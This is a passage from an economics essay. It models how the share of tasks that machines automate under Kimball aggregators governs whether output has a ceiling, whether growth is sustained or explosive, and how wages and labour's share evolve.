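| 1,000,000 | 314 | 445,000 |

The Kimball economy's output passes the CES ceiling of 316 at about 580 units of capital per unit of labour. At ten units, the Kimball and CES economies produce almost the same output.

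In the running example, output can have a ceiling even though σ rises without limit as a task becomes scarce, because manual tasks may never become scarce enough for substitution to become easy. With half the tasks automated, l/Y never falls below 0.4, where σ is still only 0.75.

Output may have a ceiling even in an economy that reaches this region. With 70 percent of tasks automated, l/Y ends at 0.16, where σ for a manual task is about 1.13, but output still stops at 21 L. This is consistent with Palivos and Karagiannis, who show that the return to capital has a floor if the elasticity between capital and labour as a whole ends up above 1. In this economy that elasticity falls to 0.5, because the automated tasks become so abundant that further machines can hardly replace anything. With 90 percent automated, the elasticity rises without limit. A high elasticity for scarce manual tasks is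 therefore not enough for unlimited growth, which also depends on how many tasks are automated.

Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that accelerating growth requires machines to take over the vast majority of the weak links. The example's threshold of 83 percent is also a vast majority, so it gives little support to the view that automating a few industries would be enough. Unlike in the CES account, however, people can keep doing the last sixth of the tasks permanently once the threshold is reached.

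### Tasks that are dispensable only one at a time

In the running example, whether a task is essential depends on how many other tasks are also missing.

With 100 equally weighted tasks, each done in the amount 1, output is 1. If one task disappears and the rest stay the same, output falls to 0.94. It falls to 0.4 if ten disappear and to 0.04 if sixteen do, so any sixteen tasks are dispensable together. Any seventeen are essential, because without them output is zero and no increase in the other 83 can restore it. Those 83 contribute at most 1.2 each, which brings the average only to 0.996, short of the required 1.

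A hospital can similarly get through a week without porters, because nurses push the beds, or without records clerks, because doctors write things down themselves. But if the porters, clerks, cleaners, cooks and receptionists all stay at home, nobody is left to cover for them. A manager who tested each group's importance by sending only that group home for a week would wrongly conclude that the hospital needed none of them.

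Tasks are dispensable if some finite increase in the other tasks can make up for their loss, but losing them can still reduce output sharply. In the example economy, each one percent of tasks lost reduces output by six percent of its original level. After losing a tenth of its tasks, the economy needs two and a half times as much of every other task to restore its original output.

Under constant returns, doubling both k and l doubles output, so output per unit of k depends only on the ratio of l to k. An economy with fixed labour and ever more machines therefore approaches the same mix of tasks as one with fixed machines and ever less labour. If the automated tasks can produce output without manual work, say 0.4 units per unit of k, then output is always at least 0.4k and grows without limit as k does. This argument holds for every constant-returns aggregator whose output never falls when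 a task increases. Output can also grow without limit when manual tasks are essential, as it does under Cobb-Douglas.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, proves a related result, also for a general aggregator with constant returns. The model has a finite number of kinds of work. People can do all of them, and computers eventually can too, each with a finite amount of computing resources. These resources grow without limit. Restrepo calls work a "bottleneck" if unlimited growth in output requires the amount of that work, or the value of an additional unit of it, to grow without limit too. Work is "supplementary" if output can grow without limit while both stay bounded. The economy eventually automates all bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work entirely to people, and output still ends up growing in step with computing resources.

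Output can therefore grow without limit, with some work left to people, even without Kimball's particular form. But Restrepo assumes that machines could do everything, including making up for a therapist's "human touch" with enough computation. The proof begins by showing that spreading computing resources evenly over all kinds of work would then make output grow in proportion to them. People keep some supplementary work only because their labour is too cheap to be worth replacing. In the threshold calculation, by contrast, machines cannot do the manual tasks at all. Output grows because the economy can manage with very little of the manual tasks relative to everything else, and 1 − b* is the largest share of tasks that can stay manual while output still grows without limit.

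The two classifications also differ on CES. Under CES the price of a task is (Y/x)^(1/σ), which grows without limit if Y does and x doesn't. Every task is therefore a bottleneck in Restrepo's sense at any finite σ, even at σ = 2, where output is unbounded and no task is essential. So bottleneck work is a wider category than work that caps output. Under a Kimball aggregator, a task can be supplementary only if it has a choke price, as tasks in the running example do.

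Both of Restrepo's definitions apply to one kind of work at a time. In the economy with 100 tasks, each task is supplementary, but growth stops if people keep seventeen of them. This is not a problem in Restrepo's model, where the economy can automate whichever tasks it needs to. But if laws or the limits of machines determine which tasks stay manual, checking that each one is supplementary is not enough to show that growth can continue.

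### When tasks differ

A single function Υ treats all tasks alike, whether running a power station or decorating a cake. The wider class that Matsuyama and Ushchev describe lets each good have its own function. If the goods are tasks, output is the value of Y at which the average of Υᵢ(xᵢ/Y) over all tasks equals 1, where Υᵢ is the function for task i. One unit of every task still makes one unit of output.

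When each function has finite limits, the same comparison of gains and losses still applies. Output is unbounded if the possible gains Υᵢ(∞) − Υᵢ(1), summed over the automated tasks, are at least as large as the possible losses Υᵢ(1) − Υᵢ(0), summed over the manual ones. There is no longer a single threshold share, because the result depends on which tasks are automated.

Suppose, as before, that each automated task can add at most 0.2. The possible loss is 1 for half the tasks and 0.4 for the other half, which are easier to do without. If people keep only tasks with a possible loss of 0.4, two automated tasks cover each manual one and the threshold is two thirds. If they keep only tasks with a possible loss of 1, the threshold is five sixths. An economy with three quarters of its tasks automated could therefore be above or below the threshold, depending on which tasks people keep.

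One objection is that output must be zero without certain essentials, since people cannot live without food and machines cannot run without energy. Restrepo lists food and energy among the likely bottlenecks, along with shelter, maintaining infrastructure, science, decision making, logistics and national security. The candidates for supplementary work include crafts, literature, hospitality, design, customer support and the work of judges. Restrepo offers these lists only as illustrations.

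To see what the objection implies, let food and energy make up 5 percent of tasks, with the function

Υ(z) = 1.25 − 0.25 z^(−2/3).

When every task is equal, these tasks have the same price and the same elasticity of 0.6 as all others. But their function has no lower limit, so output is zero without them. The other 95 percent of tasks follow the running example.

If people do all the food and energy tasks and machines do everything else, output has a ceiling of about 65 l. All the labour is on a twentieth of the tasks, so this ceiling is about 1,300 L. The objection holds for this economy, even though 95 percent of its tasks are automated. If machines instead do the food and energy tasks and people do some of the others, output is unbounded once machines do 83.1 percent of all tasks, a slightly smaller share than in the original example. An indispensable task blocks unbounded growth only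 if people do it, because the amount of an automated task grows with capital.

Between these extremes, machines may do most of an indispensable activity but not all of it. If people do a tenth of the food and energy tasks, which make up 0.5 percent of all tasks, and machines do everything else, the ceiling on output is about 412,000 L. The objection still holds, strictly speaking, but other limits would stop growth long before output reached that ceiling. Some tasks within an indispensable industry are also probably dispensable, such as sorting apples by hand in food production.

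How much food an economy needs depends mainly on how many people live in it. But a Kimball aggregator, like any aggregator with constant returns, makes the need for each task depend on how much of that task is done relative to output. It therefore treats a fixed harvest in an economy a thousand times richer like a harvest a thousand times smaller in today's economy. If the population is constant, that is wrong, since the same harvest would feed the same people. The fact that people would starve without food is good evidence that output would be zero without it, but poor evidence that a constant supply of food would limit the output of everything else. An economist would have to give up constant returns to represent this distinction.

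Energy is different because more machines generally need more of it, and its supply may run into physical limits even if machines do all the work of providing it. Trammell and Korinek explain that a natural resource in fixed supply, if it is a gross complement to capital and labour, eventually limits output even after machines have taken over all the work. They doubt that this will matter in the foreseeable future. Natural resources earn less than 5 percent of income, their share is not rising appreciably, and the world uses energy at less than a five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth's surface. The small income share is weaker evidence than the abundance of sunlight, because a gross complement earns little while it is plentiful. A physical limit of this kind would apply equally to an economy with no manual tasks, so it is not an argument against partial automation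 in particular.

The objection has more force where people do indispensable work and intend to keep it. Restrepo's list of likely bottlenecks includes decision making and national security, and a society might well reserve part of each for people however capable machines became. Whether this would cap output depends on what happens as such work becomes scarce relative to everything else. The loss is limited if a government can run an economy a thousand times larger with the same number of human decisions, each covering more. But if every additional factory needs its own human decision, the function has no lower limit and output has a ceiling.

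An economy can also escape the ceiling when people do all of the indispensable work. If some automated tasks, however few, have a function with no upper limit, their gains eventually cover any loss. Suppose a few automated tasks follow the logarithm, as in Cobb-Douglas, while people produce all the food. Output is then unbounded, but it grows too slowly to seem so to people living in the economy. In the long run, it rises only with the 1.5th power of the logarithm of capital. By this rule, raising capital from a thousand units to a million would multiply output by about 2.8, and multiplying output by 2.8 again would require raising capital to a trillion units.

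### Why one elasticity does not determine the threshold

In the running example, c sets both the elasticity and the threshold. With all tasks equal, σ is (1 + c)/2 and b* is 1/(1 + c), so b* = 1/(2σ). An economist who was sure of this functional form could measure σ and calculate b*, getting 0.833 if σ = 0.6 or 0.625 if σ = 0.8. This works only because c is the function's only parameter, so σ determines c and therefore b*.

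A graph of Υ′, the slope of Υ, against relative quantity z shows how much freedom there is in general in choosing Υ. The curve must stay above zero because Υ is increasing, and must fall from left to right because Υ is concave. Any smooth curve with these two properties gives a valid Kimball aggregator. The area under the curve between z = 0 and z = 1 is Υ(1) − Υ(0), the possible loss on a manual task. The area to the right of z = 1 is Υ(∞) − Υ(1), the possible gain on an automated task. The threshold b* is therefore the first area divided by the sum of the two. In the running example, the areas are 1 and 0.2.

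The elasticity where all tasks are equal determines only how steeply this curve falls at z = 1 relative to its height there. The height has no economic meaning, because stretching the curve vertically changes both areas by the same factor and leaves output the same.

Redrawing the curve outside a small neighbourhood of z = 1 leaves σ at z = 1 unchanged, but it can move the threshold to any value between 0 and 1. To the right, the curve can drop almost to zero at once, which makes the right-hand area as small as one likes, or trail off slowly, which makes it as large as one likes. With the left-hand area left at 1, right-hand areas of 0.01, 1 and 9 give thresholds of 0.99, 0.5 and 0.1. If the curve trails off so slowly that the right-hand area is infinite, any automated share above zero is enough for output to grow without limit. If instead the curve rises so steeply towards z = 0 that the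 left-hand area is infinite, while the right-hand area stays finite, output has a ceiling at every share below 1.

Knowing σ over a wider range does not help much. The aggregators in the next table all match the running example when a task's relative quantity is between a half and two, so each has σ = 0.6 at z = 1. They differ only outside that range, where each has a constant elasticity. The elasticity jumps at the edges of the range, but smoothing the jumps would hardly change the results.

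| σ when z is below 0.5 | σ when z is above 2 | Threshold share |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.39 |
| 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.94 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | none: output has a ceiling at every share below 1 |
| 2 | 1.1 | none: any share above 0 is enough |

How many tasks people can keep while output grows without limit depends on both the scarcity of human work and how useful it is to have much more of what machines already do. In the table, with σ at 2 for scarce tasks, raising σ for abundant tasks from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the threshold from 77 to 39 percent of tasks, even though abundant tasks are gross complements at both values.

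## From unbounded output to sustained growth

Above the threshold share, output can exceed any level if there is enough capital, but it won't necessarily keep growing. People have to save part of their output to build capital, and capital wears out, so a larger stock needs more replacement every year. An economy just above the threshold may end up using all its saving for replacement.

### The accumulation condition

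Suppose an economy saves a constant share s of its output and turns it into capital, while a share δ of its capital wears out each year. Capital then grows at the rate

s · Y/K − δ.

Output per unit of capital, Y/K, falls as capital accumulates because the same workforce must serve a growing economy. Above the threshold, it falls only to a positive limit, A(b), which depends on the automated share. If the saving rate s times A(b) is greater than the depreciation rate δ, capital keeps growing forever, and in the long run both capital and output grow at the rate s · A(b) − δ. If s · A(b) is smaller than δ, capital grows only until saving is just enough to replace what wears out.

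In the running example, output approaches (6b − 5)k, where k = K/b, so

A(b) = (1.2b − 1)/(0.2b).

A(b) is 0 at the threshold of five sixths, 0.44 when nine tenths of tasks are automated, and 1 when machines do everything. If the economy saves 20 percent of output and 5 percent of capital wears out each year, growth requires A(b) to be above 0.25, so b must be above about 0.87. The next table uses these rates. As before, L is what the economy would produce if people did every task.

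| Automated share | Output with unlimited capital | Output with 20 percent saving |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | at most 125 L | levels off at 53 L |
| 0.85 | no limit | levels off at 245 L |
| 0.9 | no limit | grows 3.9 percent a year in the long run |
| 0.95 | no limit | grows 9.7 percent a year in the long run |
| 1 | no limit | grows 15 percent a year in the long run |

When the automated share of tasks is 0.85, the economy is above the threshold for unbounded output (0.833) but below the threshold for sustained growth (0.87), so output stops growing at 245 L. Above the second threshold, the long-run growth rate rises steeply with the automated share, and automating the last tenth of tasks nearly quadruples it.

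The condition also assumes that output is a single good, which people can either consume or install as a machine. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy that makes machines and consumer goods differently. If machines can build more machines without people, capital may grow quickly even though labour still limits the supply of consumer goods. If tasks in the consumer sector are gross complements under CES, consumption growth then depends on how fast labour becomes more productive, however many machines there are. In the Cobb-Douglas case, consumption grows at a fixed fraction of capital's growth rate. Accumulation therefore depends on the automated share in mining, construction and machine-building, which could be quite different from the share in restaurants and schools.

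### Saving in growth theory

The reasoning goes back to Solow's *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (1956), which studied an economy that saves a constant share of its output while its labour force grows at a constant rate. With most production functions, capital per worker settles at a stable level. The exception is an economy that is "so productive and saves so much" that capital and output per worker grow without limit, which requires capital to outgrow the labour force forever. In the running example, with the labour force growing by one percent a year, output per person would keep growing only if b were above about 0.88.

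A Cobb-Douglas aggregator puts no ceiling on output, but it never meets Solow's requirement for sustained growth. With half the tasks automated, a saving rate of 20 percent and depreciation of 5 percent, the economy stops growing at 64 units of capital and 16 units of output per unit of labour. More capital would raise output further, but the economy would not save enough to replace the capital that wears out.

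*A Convex Model of Equilibrium Growth* (Jones and Manuelli, 1990) studies growth in an economy with fixed factors and no increasing returns. In the model, the long-run growth rate depends on people's tastes as well as on technology and policy. Tastes matter because people choose how much to save, and they tend to save more when the return is higher.

In Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, households subtract depreciation and a 4 percent allowance for impatience from the return on capital, then let their consumption grow at half the remainder. In the running example with nine tenths of tasks automated, this rule raises long-run growth from 3.9 percent a year to about 18 percent. It also lowers the share of tasks that must be automated for sustained growth from 0.87 to about 0.85. But households would have to save 51 percent of output, far more than almost any country saves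 today.

Full automation doesn't guarantee fast growth either, because growth also depends on how much households save. In Korinek and Suh's simulation, output grows 18 percent a year once machines can do every task. Each year, a unit of capital produces half a unit of output, and a tenth of the capital wears out. Their equations imply that households save 56 percent of output at that growth rate. If households saved 20 percent, their saving would only replace the capital that wears out, and long-run growth would be zero.

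### More productive machines

All the figures for the running example assume that one unit of capital does one unit of a task per year, as one unit of labour does. Capital is made from output, so a machine that costs what one worker could make in a year in an economy without machines does one worker's work. Trammell and Korinek interpret the productivity of capital when machines do everything as the number of machines that one machine can build per year, which is one in the running example.

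If a unit of capital does *a* units of a task per year, growth requires s · *a* · A(b) > δ. The results below use the same rates of saving and wear as before.

| Units of a task per unit of capital per year | Automated share needed for growth | Long-run growth with nine tenths automated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | no share is enough | none |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | none |
| 1 | 0.87 | 3.9 percent |
| 2 | 0.85 | 12.8 percent |
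| 10 | 0.84 | 84 percent |

Better machines reduce the required share towards five sixths, but never below it. When 80 percent of tasks are automated, better machines bring output closer to its ceiling of 125 L without raising it.

### Capped, exponential and accelerating growth

If the automated share and the productivity of machines and people stay constant, output either levels off or ends up growing exponentially, at a constant percentage rate. At the boundary between these two cases, output grows forever, but its growth rate falls to zero. Growth accelerates if the percentage rate keeps rising.

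Above the threshold, steady improvement in machines is enough to make growth accelerate. Suppose machine productivity, a, starts at 1 and rises by 2 percent a year. With nine tenths of tasks automated, the long-run growth rate that the current machines would support rises from 3.9 percent to 12.8 percent in about 35 years. With 85 percent automated, the economy doesn't meet the accumulation condition at first, but it does after about 38 years. Trammell and Korinek describe robots that double their numbers in one year and triple them in the next. They also show that people would not normally cut their saving fast enough to prevent the acceleration, unless they become less and less willing to trade consumption now for consumption later as they get richer.

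In that case the growth rate rises exponentially, and output stays finite at every date. Hyperbolic growth is faster. Suppose an economy grows at 4 percent a year and its growth rate rises in proportion to its output. The first doubling takes 12.5 years, the next takes 6.25, and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so output becomes infinite after 25 years, a point economists call a singularity. No physical economy can reach it, so such a prediction means that growth speeds up until something outside the model stops it.

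### Automated research

Machines may improve because other machines do the research. Trammell and Korinek use a standard model in which the level of technology, T, grows at a rate proportional to

T^(−β) · R^λ,

where R is the amount of research. A larger β means that ideas become harder to find faster as technology advances. A smaller λ means that adding researchers helps less, for example because they duplicate each other's work. With a fixed number of human researchers, technological progress gradually slows down.

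Suppose capital takes over research while people still limit production, as they do below the threshold share. If technology makes people more productive, output rises in proportion to T even with a fixed workforce. Capital, including the machines doing research, rises with output, so R is proportional to T and technology grows at a rate proportional to T^(λ − β). Growth is exponential if λ equals β and hyperbolic if λ is larger. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls toward zero. Automated research could thus sustain growth even if automation in production stays below the threshold, because it would keep raising the ceiling on output.

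The evidence on λ/β is mixed. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and coauthors of about one third for the whole economy, which is below the level needed. At that ratio, with a growing population, automated research would raise long-run growth only from a third to a half of the population's growth rate. Another estimate, which accounts for average ability falling as more people become researchers, is three fifths. Copies of the best AI researcher would avoid this decline in ability. For computer chips the ratio is about 5, and for the efficiency of AI software it also seems to be above 1. These last two figures are probably overestimates because they leave out what the chip and software industries learned from others.

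Even a low ratio allows a burst of progress, because the amount of research could rise very quickly. If AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about ten million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. That capacity has been doubling about every ten months.

Some models predict no explosion, no matter how much research is automated. If experiments must be done in sequence, adding researchers can speed up progress only up to a point. If each invention quickly makes the previous one worthless, firms will not pay for a faster stream of inventions. Research may also need information that only real economic activity produces. These are reasons to treat λ as uncertain, even where the historical estimate looks high.

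Above the accumulation threshold, automated research has a much stronger effect. When capital enters production with the exponent α and research with the exponent ξ, Trammell and Korinek find that growth is hyperbolic if

ξ/(1 − α) > β.

The division by 1 − α reflects a loop in which better technology raises output, higher output allows more investment in capital, and more capital raises output again. If machines do all the research and λ/β is one third, the condition holds once α exceeds two thirds. Aghion and colleagues' original proof of a result of this kind contained an error that Trammell found and corrected. *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (Jones 2026) includes a cleaner proof by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, an OpenAI model.

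A Kimball economy that meets the accumulation condition behaves in the long run as if α were 1, because output becomes proportional to capital. The left side of the condition is then infinite for any positive ξ. If research improves the machines, growth is hyperbolic no matter how hard ideas are to find, even though people still do some production tasks. But people may also keep some research tasks. If those tasks cap the total amount of research, machines improve ever more slowly, and growth still accelerates but without a singularity.

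### A threshold of 13 percent

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, derive a condition for explosive growth in an economy with several research sectors that can help one another. For instance, better chips make AI research cheaper, and better AI helps to design chips. Higher output also pays for more research, which raises output further. Growth explodes if these two feedback loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

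*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the four economists' column explaining the paper, calculates from estimates of past returns to research that automating 13 percent of tasks in every sector would be enough for explosive growth. Automating 8 percent would double long-run growth. Automating a task in hardware research has about ten times the effect of automating a task in making final goods. In one simulation, AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work elsewhere, and a singularity follows within six years.

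The condition from Trammell and Korinek helps to show where such a low number comes from. Let AI take over a fraction f of workers' tasks in both production and research. Suppose that workers originally earn two thirds of income in production and do all the research. Then 1 − α is (2/3)(1 − f) and ξ is λf, so growth explodes if

(λ/β) · f > (2/3)(1 − f).

With λ/β at one third, f has to exceed 67 percent. If research in every field paid off as well as chip research has, with λ/β at 5, f would have to exceed only 12 percent. This one-sector calculation is much cruder than the multi-sector model, but it suggests that the 13 percent depends heavily on whether the high returns in computing continue and spread to the rest of the economy.

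The 13 percent threshold also depends on Cobb-Douglas. Davidson and colleagues follow Zeira in setting σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 1, and say that this rules out bottlenecks from the tasks that only people can do. If tasks were gross complements under CES, growth would trail off unless automation kept spreading fast enough. They consider such bottlenecks important, and present the 13 percent as a statement about what is possible. Even above the threshold, an explosion could take many decades if the feedback is only just strong enough.

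The 13 percent and the threshold share in the running example therefore measure different things. The 13 percent counts only tasks that AI takes over from workers, whereas b also includes what machines already do, and it relies on research as well as accumulation. The two models also differ in how much extra capital raises output. Under Cobb-Douglas, a one percent rise in capital always raises output by α percent. In the running example, as capital becomes abundant, the effect of a one percent rise tends towards one percent if b is above the threshold share and towards zero if b is below it. A Kimball economy could thus do much worse than Davidson and colleagues calculate when 13 percent of tasks are automated, and better when 90 percent are.

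### A fixed natural resource

A resource in fixed supply weakens the accumulation condition even if it is not a strict bottleneck. Trammell and Korinek focus on the Cobb-Douglas case, in which land or minerals always earn the same share of income. As machines accumulate, there is less land per machine, so output per unit of capital eventually falls to zero, and accumulation alone cannot sustain growth, whatever share of tasks is automated.

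How soon this matters depends on the resource's share of income. If the share is 5 percent and the resource is scaled so that an economy without machines still produces L, output in the running example levels off at about 57,000 L with nine tenths of tasks automated, and above 200 billion L with every task automated. The resource prevents unlimited growth in both economies, but the limit is likely to be noticeable only in the first.

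Technology can keep growth going. If machines do all the work and general productivity rises at a constant rate, output grows at that rate divided by the resource's share. With a share of 5 percent, productivity growth of one percent a year gives output growth of 20 percent. Automated research can still make growth hyperbolic. At the same 5 percent share, the condition ξ/(1 − α) > β holds when ξ/β is more than one twentieth, and even the economy-wide estimate of ξ/β is one third, well above that threshold.

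The prospects are worse if the resource is a gross complement to everything else. Output then eventually grows only as fast as people or machines find ways to use the resource more efficiently. If λ is below β, growth eventually slows, even with all production and research automated. Trammell and Korinek expect a long period of accelerating growth first, because the slowdown begins only after the resource becomes a large part of total costs.

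### When automation outruns capital

Growth can also be fast for a time in an economy that fails every long-run condition. If automation spreads faster than people can build machines, machines become the scarce input and output equals capital plus labour, K + L. Korinek and Suh prove that this happens whenever the automated share of tasks exceeds K/(K + L), whatever the elasticity of substitution. For example, if 90 percent of tasks are automated, output is the same under CES as under any Kimball aggregator until capital reaches nine units per unit of labour.

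To stay in this position, an economy has to automate the remaining tasks as fast as it accumulates capital. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, where σ is 0.5 and capital can grow by 18 percent a year, machines would have to take over more than 18 percent of the remaining tasks every year. If the automation rate is between 9 and 18 percent, capital becomes abundant again, but output still grows by 18 percent a year in the long run. Below 9 percent, the automation rate limits growth, and output grows at twice that rate. In their business-as-usual case, one percent of the remaining tasks are automated each year, so output grows by 2 percent a year.

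They also simulate a "bout of automation", in which AI quickly takes over many tasks and leaves a long tail that is much harder to automate. Capital is scarce at first and catches up around the ninth year. After that, growth again depends on how quickly machines take over the remaining tasks.

The same thing happens in the running example if the automated share jumps to nine tenths and stays there. If the economy starts with one unit of capital per unit of labour, and saves and replaces capital at the earlier rates, it takes about ten years to reach nine units. Output grows by 15 to 18 percent a year during that time, and the aggregator begins to matter only afterwards. The table shows how fast capital grows.

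| Capital per unit of labour | CES with σ = 0.6 | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17 percent | 17 percent |
| 100 | 8 percent | 10 percent |
| 1,000 | never reached | 5 percent |
| 10,000 | never reached | 4 percent |

Under CES, the economy stops growing at about 690 units of capital, with output of 172 L, well short of its ceiling of 316 L. The economy in the running example never stops growing. But output grows at double-digit rates for about 19 years under CES and 21 years in the running example, so an observer could learn little from two decades of very fast growth about which economy this was.

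*Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* reached a similar conclusion earlier with a richer model. It starts from a 2023 model by Tom Davidson, in which larger AI training runs let machines do more tasks, and adds a limit after which no more tasks are automated. The results for world output are as follows.

| Limit on automation | Highest annual growth | Years of double-digit growth |
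|---|---|---|
| 99 percent | 81 percent | 2037–2100 |
| 90 percent | 60 percent | 2038–2072 |
| 80 percent | 44 percent | 2038–2052 |
| 60 percent | 23 percent | 2038–2048 |
| 40 percent | 12 percent | 2044–2049 |
| 20 percent | 6 percent | none |

The post also replaces the limit with a long tail of tasks that need up to a billion times more computing power to automate. In some of these runs, growth peaks before automation is complete, because a few very hard tasks delay its completion without holding back most of the gains.

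The dates are much less certain than the pattern. The simulations start with no automation by AI and assume that businesses start using AI for a task as soon as a training run is large enough. Jones and Tonetti, who fitted a weak-links model to past automation, get explosive growth only after about 75 years, according to a summary of their economics webinar for Markus' Academy.

In the post's model, growth eventually falls back at every automation limit in the table. With the running example's aggregator, growth would still fall back if automation stopped at 80 percent of tasks, but if it stopped at 95 percent, growth would settle at nearly 10 percent a year, even if people never got any better at the remaining tasks.

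## Wages and the tasks left to people

If the share of tasks automated is above the threshold and the economy keeps growing, people may still do the same manual tasks, in the same amounts, forever. Their wages then depend on how much buyers will pay for those tasks as everything else becomes abundant.

### The wage as a task price

One worker does one unit of a manual task per year, so in a competitive market the wage is the price of that task. In the notation used for task prices, the wage w and the yearly return r on a unit of capital are

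w = Υ′(l/Y)/D and r = Υ′(k/Y)/D,

where D is again the average of zΥ′(z) over all tasks. Before there are any machines, people do every task in equal amounts and the wage is 1. Wages below are multiples of that level.

In the running example with nine tenths of tasks automated, wages do not rise at first. Until there are nine units of capital per worker, output is K + L, so another worker adds exactly 1 to output. If the economy starts with one unit of capital per worker, labour's share of income falls from a half to a tenth by the end of this phase.

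After that, manual work becomes scarce relative to output and its price climbs. As l/Y goes to zero, the slope Υ′ for manual tasks approaches 6. For automated tasks k/Y approaches 2.5, where the slope is 0.0329. D therefore approaches 0.9 × 2.5 × 0.0329, or 0.0741, which gives a wage of 6/0.0741 = 81 and a return on capital of 0.444. Payments to labour and capital add up to output, so output approaches

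0.444K + 81L.

The wage stops at 81 because manual tasks in this example have a choke price, which is 36 times the price of an ordinary task. Abundant machine work has raised the value of an ordinary task from 1 to 2.25 units of output, and 36 times 2.25 is 81.

An 81-fold rise in wages is as much as 222 years of growth at two percent would bring, but output rises far more. With 9,000 units of capital and one unit of labour, output is about 4,080, the wage is 76, and labour's share is about 2 percent. People's incomes then depend far more on what they own than on their work. Once the wage has levelled off, 182 units of capital bring in as much income as a job, and that is a fiftieth of the average holding in an economy with 9,000 units per worker.

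### Why labour's share vanishes

Labour's share falls in the running example and in any other case where output eventually grows in proportion to capital, provided that labour and technology are fixed, returns to scale are constant and markets are competitive.

Let Y/K settle at some positive number A. Each additional unit of capital adds no more than the one before, so the return r can only fall as capital accumulates. It cannot fall below A, because in the long run output per unit of capital is just the average of what all the units added, and if r ended up below A, that average would too. Capital's income is therefore at least AK. Labour's share is then at most

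1 − AK/Y,

which goes to zero because Y/K approaches A.

This argument limits labour's share but not the wage, which may rise forever as long as it rises more slowly than output. Ray and Mookherjee, in the *Review of Economic Dynamics*, describe an economy in which wages grow without bound while labour's share converges to zero. Capital accumulation alone produces this result, even if capital and labour are very hard to substitute within each industry. Trammell and Korinek offer horses and sailboats as a comparison. Motor vehicles and motorboats replaced them for most uses, but real spending on horses and sailboats has since risen and fallen with technology and taste without approaching zero.

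### Wages under different aggregators

Under CES the wage is (Y/l)^(1/σ). Aghion and colleagues derive the ratio of capital's share to labour's share, which is

(b/(1 − b))^(1 − ρ) · (K/L)^ρ.

A tenfold increase in capital divides this ratio by 4.6 at σ = 0.6 (ρ = −2/3) and multiplies it by 3.2 at σ = 2 (ρ = 1/2). The table gives the wage, with labour's share in brackets, when nine tenths of tasks are automated.

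| Capital per unit of labour | CES, σ = 0.6 | CES, σ = 1 | CES, σ = 2 | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 (11%) | 1.1 (10%) | 1.0 (10%) | 1.2 (11%) |
| 100 | 24 (36%) | 8.7 (10%) | 3.1 (3%) | 15 (20%) |
| 1,000 | 139 (72%) | 69 (10%) | 9.6 (1%) | 54 (11%) |
| 10,000 | 259 (92%) | 551 (10%) | 30 (0.3%) | 77 (1.7%) |
| 1,000,000 | 313 (99.6%) | 34,800 (10%) | 300 (0.03%) | 81 (0.02%) |

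When σ is 0.6, output is capped, nearly all of it eventually goes to workers, and the wage approaches the cap of 316. When σ is 2, the wage rises without limit, doubling each time output quadruples, while labour's share of output falls toward zero. In the running example, labour's share also falls toward zero, but the wage levels off.

Workers who cared only about their wage would have no reason to prefer the economy that grows. At 10,000 units of capital, the capped economy produces a sixteenth as much as the running example but pays more than three times the wage. At a million units, it still pays slightly more than the economy with σ at 2. The Cobb-Douglas economy pays the highest wage in the long run, because its output has no ceiling and labour's share stays at a tenth.

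In the running example, labour's share rises to about 20 percent at 100 units of capital, then falls. At first the economy looks like a CES economy with σ below 1, so a rising labour share during an AI boom would not rule out a later collapse in that share.

The wage levels off in the running example, but not under all Kimball aggregators. One of the alternatives considered earlier has σ = 2 for tasks at less than half the ordinary quantity and σ = 0.5 for tasks at more than twice it, with a threshold share of 0.77. It has no choke price, so with nine tenths of tasks automated the wage rises forever, as it does under CES with σ = 2. This aggregator and the running example both let output grow without limit while people keep a tenth of the tasks, and both have σ = 0.6 when all task quantities are equal. Their wage paths differ because the two aggregators imply different demand for extremely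 scarce work.

### More automation can mean lower wages

In the running example, when b is above the threshold share, the limit on the wage is 7.2b/(1.2b − 1), which falls as b rises. The next table shows where wages end up if capital is unlimited and if, instead, the economy saves 20 percent of output and 5 percent of capital wears out each year.

| Automated share | Wage with unlimited capital | Long-run wage with 20 percent saving | Labour's long-run share with 20 percent saving |
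|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 4 | 90% |
| 0.8 | 125 | 32 | 60% |
| 0.85 | 306 | 79 | 32% |
| 0.87 | 142 | 142 | falls to zero |
| 0.9 | 81 | 81 | falls to zero |
| 0.95 | 49 | 49 | falls to zero |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | falls to zero |

With a saving rate of 20 percent, the long-run wage is highest when about 87 percent of tasks are automated, which is also where growth first becomes self-sustaining. At that share, machines can only just sustain growth without people, so each hour of manual work saves a lot of machine work. Raising the automated share from 90 to 95 percent increases long-run growth from 3.9 to 9.7 percent a year but lowers the limit on the wage from 81 to 49. People who live on income from capital and people who live on wages would therefore disagree about whether to automate the next task.

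The wage drops suddenly in the last row. Above the threshold share, the wage with unlimited capital stays above 36 as long as any tasks remain manual. Once machines can do every task, a worker is worth one unit of capital, so the wage is 1. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages similarly rise and then collapse as automation becomes complete.

How far wages fall depends on an assumption that nobody can check yet. Korinek and Suh obtain their low final wage by holding one parameter of the CES function fixed while moving another. Trammell points out in a 2025 forum post that an equally reasonable choice of what to hold fixed would give an arbitrarily different wage. In the running example, the final wage is 1 because one unit of capital is assumed to do one worker's job. If the job took 50 units of capital, the final wage would be 50.

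### Land and tools

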